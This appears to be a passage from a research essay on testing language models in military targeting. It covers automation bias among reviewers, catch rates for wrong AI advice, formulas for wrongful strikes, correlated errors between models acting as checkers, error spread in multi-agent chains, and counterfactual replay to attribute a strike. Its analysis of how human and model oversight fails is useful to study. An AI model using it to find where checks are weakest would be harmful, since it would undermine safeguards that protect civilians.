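Doctors who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they judged that none of the sources supported the model's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they judged that at least one did. These numbers are small, and doctors who found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more favorably. Still, the result is worrying for targeting because an outdated database entry does support the wrong answer. A careful reviewer who opened the cited entry for the Minab school would have seen the site described as a naval building.

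*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional cases. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70 percent of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent in the group whose advice contained errors.

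If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the second group was right in about 62 percent of the others. The result shows that doctors do worse with wrong advice than with right advice. But the trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it does not show how many doctors abandoned a correct diagnosis. Some doctors in the second group may have been unable to make the diagnosis by themselves and lacked the help that the first group received.

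Experience in the task seems to help reviewers catch wrong recommendations. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 45.5 percent of the time, compared with 19.8 percent for inexperienced ones. Both groups were right about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was correct.

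Counting a wrong recommendation as caught only if the reviewer's final answer was right makes four of the experiments roughly comparable:

| Experiment | Reviewers | Share of advice that was wrong | Wrong advice caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | About 50% | About 69% (rough estimate) |
| Kahn and colleagues | 702 members of the public | About 50% | About 34% (rough estimate) |
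| Biro and colleagues, from PcMED Project | 20 primary care doctors | 22% | 33% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 46 doctors in dermatology | 12.5% | 34% |
| Dratsch and colleagues, from *Augmentation or erosion?* | 27 radiologists | 24% | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |

None of these percentages can be used as the catch rate of a targeting board. A board has several members and legal advisers, and for prepared targets it may have days. But advice was wrong far more often in these experiments than it would be in a good targeting system, and rarer errors are probably harder to catch. Professional skill and a duty to check don't guarantee that people will notice a plausible mistake, and that finding does apply to boards. Anyone who assumes that a board stops 90 percent of wrong proposals needs evidence from that board.

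### Do explanations, training or deciding first help?

Explanations have done little to make reviewers more accurate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the display people use to check AI agents' work so that it showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. One likely reason is that an explanation from the same model, based on the same documents, adds no independent evidence. When the proposed target is a building, a recent satellite image beside the text would probably help reviewers more than a written explanation.

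The effect of training is harder to assess. The doctors in Pakistan had studied the weaknesses of language models and still did worse when given wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. The radiologists' results suggest that expertise in the task is valuable, but part of the experienced radiologists' advantage could come from a greater readiness to object rather than better judgment. Medical Economics reports that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often experienced radiologists also rejected correct suggestions.

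Having reviewers make a first judgment before they see the advice is clearly not a sufficient safeguard. Participants in the aircraft, drone and dermatology experiments all answered first, and wrong advice still changed many of their answers. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs. In targeting, a first judgment based on the original evidence would also take up much of the time that the software is meant to save. It may be worth doing for a random sample of targets, because comparing the first and final decisions shows where the model changed a reviewer's mind.

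A more promising method is to plant errors in reviewers' everyday work. Many countries require airport scanners to occasionally project fictitious weapons into images of real bags, and screeners learn immediately when they have found one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on 102 students searching for a letter T that appeared in 10 percent of displays. Adding 50 displays with a T, each followed by feedback, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the other 250. False alarms stayed below 2.2 percent. In a second experiment, the benefit depended on how often the planted targets were of the same kind as the real ones, so planting wrong coordinates might do little to help reviewers notice outdated records.

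Planting false targets is safer in exercises than in a live targeting system, where one that a reviewer missed could lead to a real strike. A live system would need a software block to remove every planted target before it reached a firing unit, and that block could also fail.

### A test of the reviewers

An evaluator can reuse the folders and seeded errors from the test of the model, and have the model write its usual summaries and rankings again. Some folders should also contain correct warnings, to test whether reviewers override them.

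The share of wrong recommendations shown to reviewers should be close to the error rate found in the model test. If half of the recommendations are wrong, reviewers will soon become suspicious and catch a larger share of errors than they would in real use. But a realistic error rate requires a large test. To measure a catch rate of about 80 percent to within 10 percentage points, an evaluator needs roughly 60 wrong recommendations. If 2 percent of recommendations are wrong, that means about 3,000 folders, or 150 each for 20 reviewers, and more if the reviewers differ greatly in skill.

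The test's workload should match the unit's own records, including shift length, interruptions and pressure from commanders for more targets. One Israeli officer described reviews of 20 seconds per name, which would be an extreme setting, and Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such brief reviews in Gaza were probably wrong. Running the test at several speeds could show a commander how many more errors get through when the daily quota doubles.

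The evaluator should randomly assign reviewers to work with or without the model, giving both groups the same evidence and time limits. Without the second group, the evaluator can't tell whether the model caused reviewers to miss an error. In the dermatology study, doctors missed two-thirds of the model's errors but still made fewer mistakes overall with it than without it, which the miss rate alone would not have shown.

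Software should also record which documents each reviewer opened, for how long, and what the reviewer decided before and after seeing the model's output. A reviewer who missed an error because they never opened the satellite image needs more time or a stricter procedure, while one who studied the image and still wrongly identified a barracks needs better training or a sharper image. *Counting the Bandages* tested an AI reviewer, so its results do not predict how people behave, but they illustrate how strongly the catch rate can depend on the amount of checking. The reviewer caught 32 percent of the faulty drafts when it could look up one line, 48 percent with three lines and all of them with nine.

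Reviewers who know they are in an exercise will probably be more careful than usual. The evaluator can partly correct for this by comparing the exercise record with logs from real operations. If reviewers open six documents per target in the exercise but only two in real operations, the measured catch rate is too high.

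## Calculating the error rate of the whole chain

Tests of the model and its reviewers give an error rate for each step, but a commander also needs to know how many wrongful strikes to expect from the whole chain. The calculation is simple if each rate accounts for what the earlier steps did, but multiplying rates measured separately can badly underestimate the total. Even if a language model makes each target less likely to be wrong, it can increase the number of wrongful strikes by letting a force attack more targets.

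### The basic formula

The calculation starts with the number of proposed targets, N, and the share of them that are wrong, e. Each check then misses some of the wrong targets that reach it:

wrongful strikes = N × e × m₁ × m₂ × …

Here m₁ is the first check's miss rate (100 percent minus its catch rate), and m₂ is the second check's miss rate for the wrong targets the first one missed. Suppose staff propose 1,000 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and human reviewers are the only check. If the reviewers catch half of the wrong targets, the force carries out 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 wrongful strikes, assuming it strikes every target they approve.

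It is easy to set m₂ too low by taking it from a separate test on ordinary errors. The errors that get past the first check are, on average, harder to catch. If the second check has trouble with the same cases, it will miss a larger share of them than it missed in the test.

### When multiplying separate miss rates works

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out this problem for breast cancer screening, where software highlights suspicious features in an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. Their failure is a missed cancer, and the equivalent in targeting is a missed misidentification. If the reader and the software look for the features separately:

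share that both miss = (software's miss rate × reader's miss rate) + covariance

The covariance measures whether the cases that are hard for the software are also hard for the reader. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only if the covariance is zero. The true rate is higher than that product if the covariance is positive, and lower if it is negative, when the reader is good at the cases the software is bad at.

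For example, if two checks each miss 20 percent of wrong targets, multiplying the rates gives 4 percent missed by both. But suppose half of the wrong targets are easy to catch, so that each check misses 5 percent of them, and half are hard, so that each misses 35 percent. Each check still misses 20 percent on average, but both miss 0.25 percent of the easy targets and 12.25 percent of the hard ones, or 6.25 percent overall. That is over 50 percent more errors than the first calculation gave, even though neither check used the other's result.

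People and software find some of the same cases hard. In *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Allegretto reports that radiologists made more mistakes on exams where an AI system was more uncertain. Even so, sharing the work between the AI and the radiologists cut the radiologists' workload by 38 percent without changing the number of cancers found.

Covariance accounts for shared difficulty, but reviewers may also behave differently because they have seen the machine's output. Strigini and his co-authors doubted that readers would always follow the intended procedure of judging the X-ray before looking at the software's marks. They therefore proposed a more general formula, which uses two miss rates for the reader:

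reader's overall miss rate = (share the software catches × reader's miss rate on those) + (share the software misses × reader's miss rate on those)

Targeting evaluators need to measure separately how often reviewers catch errors the model has flagged and how often they catch errors it has not. If a reviewer catches 80 percent of flagged errors and 10 percent of unflagged ones, the overall catch rate depends on the share of errors the model flags, so it would change with a model that flags a different share.

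Separating these cases also helps to predict errors when language models pass work to one another. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that separately estimates the effects of correct and incorrect input from an earlier model. Across three system designs and three sets of tasks, it achieved a modest gain of about 0.05 in AUROC over an established method. AUROC is the chance that a predictor rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as riskier than a randomly chosen right one.

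### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The force from the first calculation, with 20 wrong targets in every 1,000, adds a language model that checks each folder before the reviewers do. The model catches 18 of the 20 errors. The reviewers now see errors so rarely, and trust the model so much, that they catch only a tenth of the remaining two. On average, 1.8 wrong targets per 1,000 get through.

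An evaluator who multiplied the model's 10 percent miss rate by the reviewers' old miss rate of 50 percent would have predicted one wrongful strike, which is too low. The model has still reduced wrongful strikes from 10 to 1.8.

If the force uses the time it saves to strike ten times as many targets, the number of wrongful strikes rises to 18. That is more than before the force had the model, even though the share of strikes that are wrongful has fallen from 1 percent to 0.18 percent.

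The model may also make mistakes of its own. If it turns five correct proposals in every 1,000 into wrong ones, for instance by merging two people's records, seven errors reach the reviewers and 6.3 get through. At ten times the tempo, 63 errors get through.

Finally, suppose that half of the original 20 errors come from an outdated database and that no check can catch them. Without the model, all ten of these get through, along with half of the other ten, for a total of 15. With the model, the ten database errors still get through. The model catches nine of the other ten, and the reviewers have a 10% chance of stopping the one that remains, so the expected total is 10.9 if the model makes no errors of its own.

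| Wrongful strikes | Reviewers alone, 1,000 targets | With the model, 1,000 targets | With the model, 10,000 targets | Increase in targets that cancels the model's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks can see every error | 10 | 1.8 | 18 | 5.6 times |
| The model also creates five errors per 1,000 | 10 | 6.3 | 63 | 1.6 times |
| Half of the original errors are invisible to every check | 15 | 10.9 | 109 | 1.4 times |
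| Both problems | 15 | 15.4 | 154 | No benefit to cancel |

The last column may be the most useful for a commander. In the first row, the force could strike five times as many targets and still have fewer wrongful strikes than before. In the third, striking 40 percent more targets is enough to cancel the reduction in wrongful strikes.

The comparison assumes that faster targeting leads to more strikes, which is not always true. If a force had a fixed list of 1,000 targets and finished it in a tenth of the time, the total would still be 1.8. But staff in both Gaza and the Iran war reportedly came under pressure to produce more targets, which is good reason to expect that faster targeting often lengthens the list. In a campaign the size of the one in Iran, which had more than 13,000 targets, each tenth of a percentage point added to the error rate means about 13 more wrongful strikes.

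The example also favors the model by assuming that reviewers catch a tenth of the model's own errors too, even if they rely on its summaries.

### Which input matters most

All four rows of the table follow from one formula:

wrongful strikes = N × {es + [e(1 − s)m₁ + k] × m₂}

Here s is the share of the original errors that no check can see, k is the number of errors the model creates per proposed target, and m₁ and m₂ are the miss rates of the model and the reviewers for the errors they can see. The last row has e = 0.02, s = 0.5, k = 0.005, m₁ = 0.1 and m₂ = 0.9. Halving one input at a time from there shows where an improvement would do the most good:

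| Input halved | Wrongful strikes |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4 |
| Proposed targets, from 1,000 to 500 | 7.7 |
| Errors that no check can see, from 10 to 5 | 10.4 |
| Reviewers' miss rate, from 90% to 45% | 12.7 |
| Errors the model creates, from 5 to 2.5 | 13.2 |
| Model's miss rate, from 10% to 5% | 15.0 |

The number of targets matters most because it multiplies everything else. The errors that no check can detect matter second most. The model's catch rate, which is probably the figure a supplier would advertise, matters least in this case because the model already catches nine out of ten of the errors it could detect.

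The ranking of these improvements depends on the starting values. If the database had no invisible errors, the total would be 6.3, and halving the reviewers' miss rate would cut it to 3.2, the same effect as halving the number of targets. Lowering the miss rate therefore helps much more once the database has few invisible errors.

The invisible errors are also the input evaluators are most likely to leave out. In a test where every seeded error has a contradicting document in the same folder, s is zero. An evaluator who ran such a test and then multiplied the separately measured miss rates would predict one wrongful strike per 1,000 targets for a system that produces 15. To estimate s, an evaluator has to compare a random sample of database entries with evidence that did not come from the database, such as a new satellite image of each site.

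### Several checks with one source

The invisible errors are an example of common-cause failure, as the stale record of the Minab school probably was. More checks of the same kind do little to reduce such errors. If the force in the last row added three more reviewers, each of whom caught half of the visible errors left, the total would fall from 15.4 to 10.7, but no number of such reviewers could bring it below ten. If it instead added one reviewer with a separate source who caught half of all the errors, including those from the database, the total would fall from 15.4 to 7.7.

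A force might instead use a second language model to check the first, but this helps only if the second model makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models on 14,042 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard and 60 percent on the second. If they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers, they would have matched 13 and 33 percent of the time.

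Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Using the two best models on the market to check each other could therefore be a less independent check than it appears.

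The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates the similarity somewhat, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and people would often pick the same ones too. The percentages also cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often both are wrong. Still, shared wrong answers are especially dangerous in targeting. If one model describes a school as a barracks and another describes it as a warehouse, the disagreement may prompt someone to look at an image, but if both describe it as a barracks, the second answer looks like confirmation of the first.

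*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

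Kohli converts the overlap into a number of effective votes, meaning how many independent judges would provide as much information:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Even an unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

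The same correlation can be used to estimate how much a second model might help in the worked example. If two models each miss a share p of the errors, and φ is the correlation between their misses, both miss a share p² + φp(1 − p). For p = 10 percent, that is 1 percent if the misses are uncorrelated and 4.5 percent if the correlation is 0.391. At that correlation, the second model still catches more than half of the errors the first one misses, but 4.5 times as many get through as if the misses were uncorrelated. The correlation for target folders could be higher or lower.

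The panel of models was worth only 2.67 votes even on the items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, so the low figure is probably not just the result of the models sharing a reasonable minority view of ambiguous sentences in Kohli's data. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly reduced the panel's worth, to 1.94 votes. Panels of people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, by an estimate that treats the individuals as interchangeable, so adding a person may help more than adding a model.

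*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar, more recent results. Ten openly available models were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges, and changing the model family, the prompt style or the random starting point of training did not remove the shared errors. All of these experiments gave the models the same material to judge. In targeting, a second model would be more useful if it searched different sources, such as business listings instead of the military database.

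### Errors passed between agents

Developers increasingly divide a task among several agents, which are language models that carry out steps and pass their results to one another. In targeting, one agent might search the databases, another summarise the results and a third rank the targets. Published measurements of such systems range from errors declining to errors spreading almost completely. None of these measurements used military tasks.

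Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran the closest test of common-cause failure. They used three Qwen models in six arrangements of agents to answer questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. They put the same false information either into the input that all the agents shared or into a single agent's input. Averaged over the six arrangements, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents received the false information, but by only about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. In the second case, the agents with clean input could presumably outweigh the misled one.

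The largest model was the most accurate in every arrangement before the researchers added false information. Its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points when all its agents shared the error, so using a better model did not protect the system from false information from a shared source.

Whether agents check one another also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system in 260 configurations, covering tasks such as financial analysis, web research and software repair. It reports that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and nobody compared their results, and by 4.4 when a coordinating agent checked them. These figures measure the extra work caused by failures of coordination, not the number of wrong answers, and the researchers estimated them from records of the agents'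 activity.

The difference in failed tasks was much smaller. By the researchers' measure, multi-agent systems failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. Agents that worked separately succeeded in 37 percent of tasks, compared with 46.6 percent for a single agent. An evaluator who put 17.2 into the formula for wrongful strikes would therefore greatly overestimate the total.

Systems in which agents checked one another made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors on average than single agents, while agents working separately made 4.6 percent more. A coordinator also reduced the rate at which agents failed to use facts established earlier, from 24.1 percent when they worked separately to 8.3 percent. These omissions resemble the lost report of children in Uruzgan.

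Passing text along a chain can also reduce errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. Each agent revised the earlier answers to questions on subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Agents corrected or weakened 54.6 percent of the claims the researchers followed and made 7.3 percent worse.

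This is weaker evidence for chains than it seems, because each model apparently always held the same place in the chain. To within rounding, GPT-5.3's average score matches that of the first agents, and Llama 3's matches that of the third agents. The score may therefore have fallen because Llama made fewer unsupported claims, not because it was revising another agent's work. Factual accuracy also fell from 78.9 to 76.9 percent, partly because agents deleted or wrongly "corrected" some true claims. In a target folder, such a deletion could remove the only sentence about a school.

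Errors can accumulate when models work on the same document for a long time. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) describes a test of 19 models that edited documents from 52 professional fields. The best models of spring 2026, including Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, had corrupted an average of 25 percent of the content after 20 interactions. That averages out to about 1.4 percent of the still-correct content per interaction, but the errors were rare and severe, so someone who checked only the first few edits could easily have found nothing wrong.

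False claims also spread widely when agents keep reusing one another's messages. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim and measured the share of agents that eventually repeated or relied on it. The share was 100 percent when all messages passed through a central agent, 98 percent when agents communicated freely, and 82 to 92 percent in layered systems. In the model the researchers fitted to these results, agents that had adopted the claim dropped it at a rate of at most 2.5 percent per round.

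These figures may be consistent with the small effect that Yu and colleagues found when they misled a single agent. Xie and colleagues counted agents that adopted a claim, while Yu and colleagues counted wrong final answers, and an agent can repeat a false detail that makes no difference to the answer. But in a target folder, a false detail that does not affect one decision may remain in the record and affect a later one.

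Because the results vary so much, an evaluator can't apply an error growth factor from the literature to a targeting system, but may be able to calculate one from tests of the separate agents. Yu and colleagues measured how each agent responded to errors in its input, then combined the responses according to which agents passed messages to which. Their predicted ranking of the conditions by how much they would spread errors had a correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that ignored the intermediate steps. Their predictions of the size of the effect were less reliable, so the method is better for finding the arrangement of agents that spreads errors most than for forecasting the number of wrongful strikes.

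### When old errors return as new data

The formula so far treats each batch of targets as independent of earlier ones. In practice, damage reports and past target lists go back into the databases that staff and software use for the next batch. In Iran, according to Klare, new target lists could follow within minutes. Reusing this information is useful when a report shows that a radar is still working, but dangerous when a report records a hit on a misidentified building as a success.

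Suppose n new errors enter the data in each cycle, and a share a of the existing ones carries over to the next. If a is less than 1, the number of errors eventually levels off:

long-run number of errors = n ÷ (1 − a)

Jamshidi and colleagues use an equation of this form for errors in text that passes between agents. If each cycle adds 20 new errors and half of the old ones carry over, the total settles at 40. If 90 percent carry over, it settles at 200. In the second case, the total is 20 after the first cycle and about 130 after the tenth, so an audit at the start of a campaign could miss most of the errors that eventually accumulate.

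Errors can also produce further errors. If a system treats past strikes as examples of valid targets, a school recorded as a barracks may lead it to propose other buildings with a similar layout. Suppose that in each cycle 90 percent of errors carry over and every 100 errors lead to 15 new ones. Then a is 1.05, and the number of errors never levels off. It would grow by 5 percent per cycle even if no more errors arrived from outside.

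Even a correct record can mislead an analyst who sees it again in a different form. Suppose the odds that a house is a weapons store are 1 to 10, and an informant's report multiplies those odds by four. The probability rises from 9 to 29 percent. A model then includes the report in a summary, which an analyst later mistakes for a second source. The analyst multiplies the odds by four again, raising the probability to 62 percent, although nobody has learned anything new about the house.

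Nobody has published the share of errors that carries over in Maven or any other targeting system. An evaluator could measure it by planting known errors in a copy of the database, running several cycles of target selection and simulated damage reports, and counting how many of the planted errors remain and how many new ones they have caused. A test that stopped after one cycle would measure only the new errors.

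## Attributing a wrongful strike to the language model

Whether a language model caused a particular wrongful strike is a separate question from whether using the model makes such strikes more frequent. Suppose a force makes ten wrongful strikes in every 1,000 without a model and eight with one. Of those eight, three would have happened anyway, and five happened only because the model merged the records of two people. The model lowered the rate but still caused those five strikes.

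### Would the strike have happened anyway?

Under the but-for test used in law, a mistake caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. To apply the test to a language model, an investigator must first decide what to compare the model's output with. Suppose a model's summary omitted a report that a building was a school, and the building was struck. The investigator could compare that summary with one that includes the report, or with a reviewer who reads the whole folder without a summary. If including the report would have prevented the strike, but the reviewer would have missed the report too, then the omission caused the strike and the decision to use a model did not.

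Counterfactual replay applies the test. The investigator restores the recorded decision, changes one input or component, and lets the model and the reviewers continue from there. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading the log is no substitute, because a log can't distinguish the cause of a failure from something that merely happened alongside it. For example, a log might show that the model dropped a warning and that the commander then approved the strike, but the commander might have ignored the same warning on another screen.

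A replay can also change the data but not the model. In an experiment described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, coding agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when they started from clean code, but only 36.5 percent when they inherited the results of earlier work. Rerunning a targeting decision with the database entry corrected would likewise separate the model's influence from that of the data. Another experiment they cite changed only the label showing where a wrong claim came from, which shifted the rate at which models openly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. An investigator could therefore test the label's effect by presenting the same old claim once as an official entry and once as an informant's report.

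The output the reviewer saw is on record, but investigators can give only probabilities for what the model would have written from a different folder, because its answers vary between runs. Suppose it omits the school in 60 of 200 runs with the original folder, and in 10 of 200 after someone adds an expiry date to the old entry. The missing date then raised the risk of an omission from 5 to 30 percent.

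Reviewers also vary, and the person who approved the strike can no longer judge it afresh, so the investigator has to recruit others from similar units who don't know the case. Suppose 90 of 100 approve the target with the recorded summary, and 20 of another 100 approve it with a summary that mentions the school. If mentioning the school never makes anyone more willing to approve, 70 of the 90 approvals, or 78 percent, depended on the omission. In the unlikely case that the ten people who rejected the target would have approved it with the corrected summary, the share rises to 80 of 90, or 89 percent. The probability that the omission made the difference is therefore between 78 and 89 percent, before allowing for the small samples. That might persuade a civil court, which decides what is more likely than not, but it would leave a criminal court with a reasonable doubt.

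Replay results are also harder to interpret when several model steps run in a chain. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) reruns one step many times while holding the earlier steps fixed, and measures how often the run still ends badly. The later steps run again too, so a harmless early step can appear important just because rerunning it gives a later step another chance to go right. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a rerun still measurably changes the outcome. In one example, a customer service agent issues a refund it should have refused, and the cause is the decision to refund, not the later command that paid the money. In a targeting system, the agent that adds a school to the strike list may also be acting on an earlier agent's mistake. Shah tested the method only on artificial cases with known answers.

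### What the records must contain

| Record | Use in a replay |
|---|---|
| Documents and database entries as they stood at the time | Prevents later corrections from hiding the error |
| Full instructions, including hidden ones and the date given to the model | Restores the task the model received |
| Exact model version, settings and search tools | Prevents a newer version from standing in for the old one |
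| Every output, including discarded ones | Shows whether staff asked again until they got the answer they wanted |
| What each reviewer saw, opened and decided, with times | Shows whether the output reached the decision |

An investigator has to compare a replay with the original run, and not only with other replays, because even a careful record can be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 moments in a simulated task where some tools failed at random, and restarted each from identical copies. The copies always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run in nine of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when the failure rate was 20 percent. The saved files lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that as well, every copy matched the original run. The experiment did not involve a language model,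 and the final results were the same throughout, so it does not show that such a gap would change a targeting decision.

An investigator may be unable to replay a model exactly if it runs on a supplier's shared servers, and can then only compare the spread of outcomes with and without the change. Shah found that a model on a local machine with fixed random numbers did repeat itself exactly. In both cases, someone has to keep a working copy of the old model. This matters for the Iran war because it began hours after the administration ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

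### Does using the model raise the rate?

Replaying one wrongful strike can't show whether the model causes more wrongful strikes than it prevents, because nobody replays the ones it prevented. The best method is to extend the randomised test of reviewers to whole teams, working with and without the model. Each team should get the same amount of time rather than the same number of target folders, or the comparison would miss any extra wrongful strikes caused by working faster.

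The exercise must be large if errors are rare. Each group would need about 7,700 targets to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in wrongful approvals from 1 to 1.5 percent. Planting errors in the folders greatly reduces this number. About 390 folders with planted errors per group are enough to detect a rise from 50 to 60 percent in the share that teams approve. Some folders should still contain no error, as in the test of the model alone.

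If the rate rises from 1 to 1.5 percent, at least a third of the wrongful approvals made with the model happened because of it. The share is higher if the model also prevented some errors, since it must then have caused that many more to produce the same rise. The rates don't show which approvals the model caused.

Comparing the periods before and after a model arrives gives much weaker evidence, because other things may change around the same time. In Somalia, the rules for strikes changed shortly before Maven's image recognition arrived. An analysis of the Iran war would face the same problem, because language models entered the targeting software around the time the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm staff, and commanders then demanded far more targets. If a force introduces a model in stages and randomly chooses which units get it first, the units still waiting provide a fair comparison in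 real operations.

### Dividing one strike among three failures

Suppose a school is struck only if three safeguards all fail: the database keeps an old entry, the model does not flag it, and the reviewer approves the target. When all three fail, correcting any one of them would prevent the strike, so each failure is necessary under the but-for test. An investigator who treated these results as shares of the blame would assign 100 percent to each failure, for a total of 300 percent.

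The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how to divide the gains of cooperation, produces shares that add up to 100 percent. It adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the result:

share of factor i = average over all orders of [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of failures added before i, and v is 1 if those failures are enough to produce the strike and 0 otherwise. Three failures can be added in six orders, and in each order the strike occurs only once the last failure is added. Each failure comes last in two of the six orders, so its share is one third.

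The but-for test is more useful for preventing a repeat. It shows that repairing any one of the three safeguards would have prevented the strike, so the force can start with the one that is cheapest and most reliable to fix. But the test is misleading when either of two failures would have been enough to cause the strike. If two models both describe a school as a barracks, and either description alone would have persuaded the reviewer, removing one changes nothing, so the test finds that neither caused the strike, while the Shapley value assigns half the responsibility to each.

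Shapley shares are useful for dividing a fixed total, such as a repair budget, or for adding up causes across hundreds of incidents without counting any strike twice. In an artificial case where a bad outcome required two failures, Shah's program estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to nearly the true total of 0.91.

But the shares depend on how the investigator divides the chain. If two reviewers had to approve the target and the investigator counts them separately, there are four necessary failures, and the model's share drops from a third to a quarter even though its error is the same. A supplier would benefit from counting as many human steps as possible. The shares also don't measure guilt, since a commander who ignored a warning and a clerk who never received one could have equal shares.

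### Can software find the faulty step?

A replay takes work, so it would help if a program could read the log of a failed run and identify the step where the run went wrong. Researchers call this failure attribution, and most look for the earliest mistake that decided the outcome. Much of their work uses Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, labeled with the faulty agent and step. According to Shah, the best early method found the right step about 14 percent of the time. *AgenTracer* (2025) reports that leading reasoning models generally score below 10 percent, and that a small model trained partly on counterfactual replays beat much larger ones by up to 18 points.

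Accuracy has since improved. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reorganised the log so that related steps appear together. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, without reorganising the log. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple program to rank the steps by their wording.

| Source | Failed runs | Right step found |
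|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 184 from Who&When | up to 47% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 126 from Who&When | 45% to 50% with the two newest models |
| Luo and colleagues | 1,140 averaging 156 steps | up to 24% |
| Duan and colleagues | 6,257 with planted errors | 91% |
| Duan and colleagues | 218 with natural errors | 27% |

Finding the responsible agent is easier than finding the responsible step. Luo and colleagues' method identified the right agent in 65 to 70 percent of the Who&When runs and in about 52 percent of the long runs. Length may not be the only reason for the drop, because the method had the correct answer to each task only in the Who&When runs.

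A tool that finds every error planted in targeting logs during an exercise may be of little use after a real strike, because planted errors can differ from natural ones. The planted errors come from *Who&When Pro* (2026), which replays successful runs and inserts one mistake in each. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that inserting the mistake can leave traces. In one group of 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7 percent of the time without reading the text. GPT-4.1, which did read the text, was right 58.8 percent of the time. Small models trained on these runs scored nearly 100 percent, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error.

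Tools that can investigate do better on a related question. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a program that decides whether a coding agent failed because of its own error or because the task was defective. This is similar to deciding whether a wrongful strike came from a model's error or a bad database entry. When it could run the code, the best version of the program agreed with people almost as closely as people agreed with one another. Weaker versions attributed failures to the task too often.

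A program that reads logs and is right about 50 percent of the time can't establish who was at fault, and even two careful analysts may reasonably name different steps. But the program could suggest where to start a replay. In Duan and colleagues' test on 126 Who&When runs, its first three choices included the right step 78 percent of the time.

### What caused the Minab strike?

The outdated entry on the Minab school was fairly clearly a but-for cause of the strike, since the building would almost certainly not have been a target if the entry had been correct. Holding back every entry that was overdue for review would probably have saved the school too, provided someone then looked at a recent image. The but-for test can't be applied to the language model, because nobody has published what it wrote about the site, if anything. Giving each known failure an equal Shapley share would be false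 precision, since nobody has shown that every one of them was necessary.

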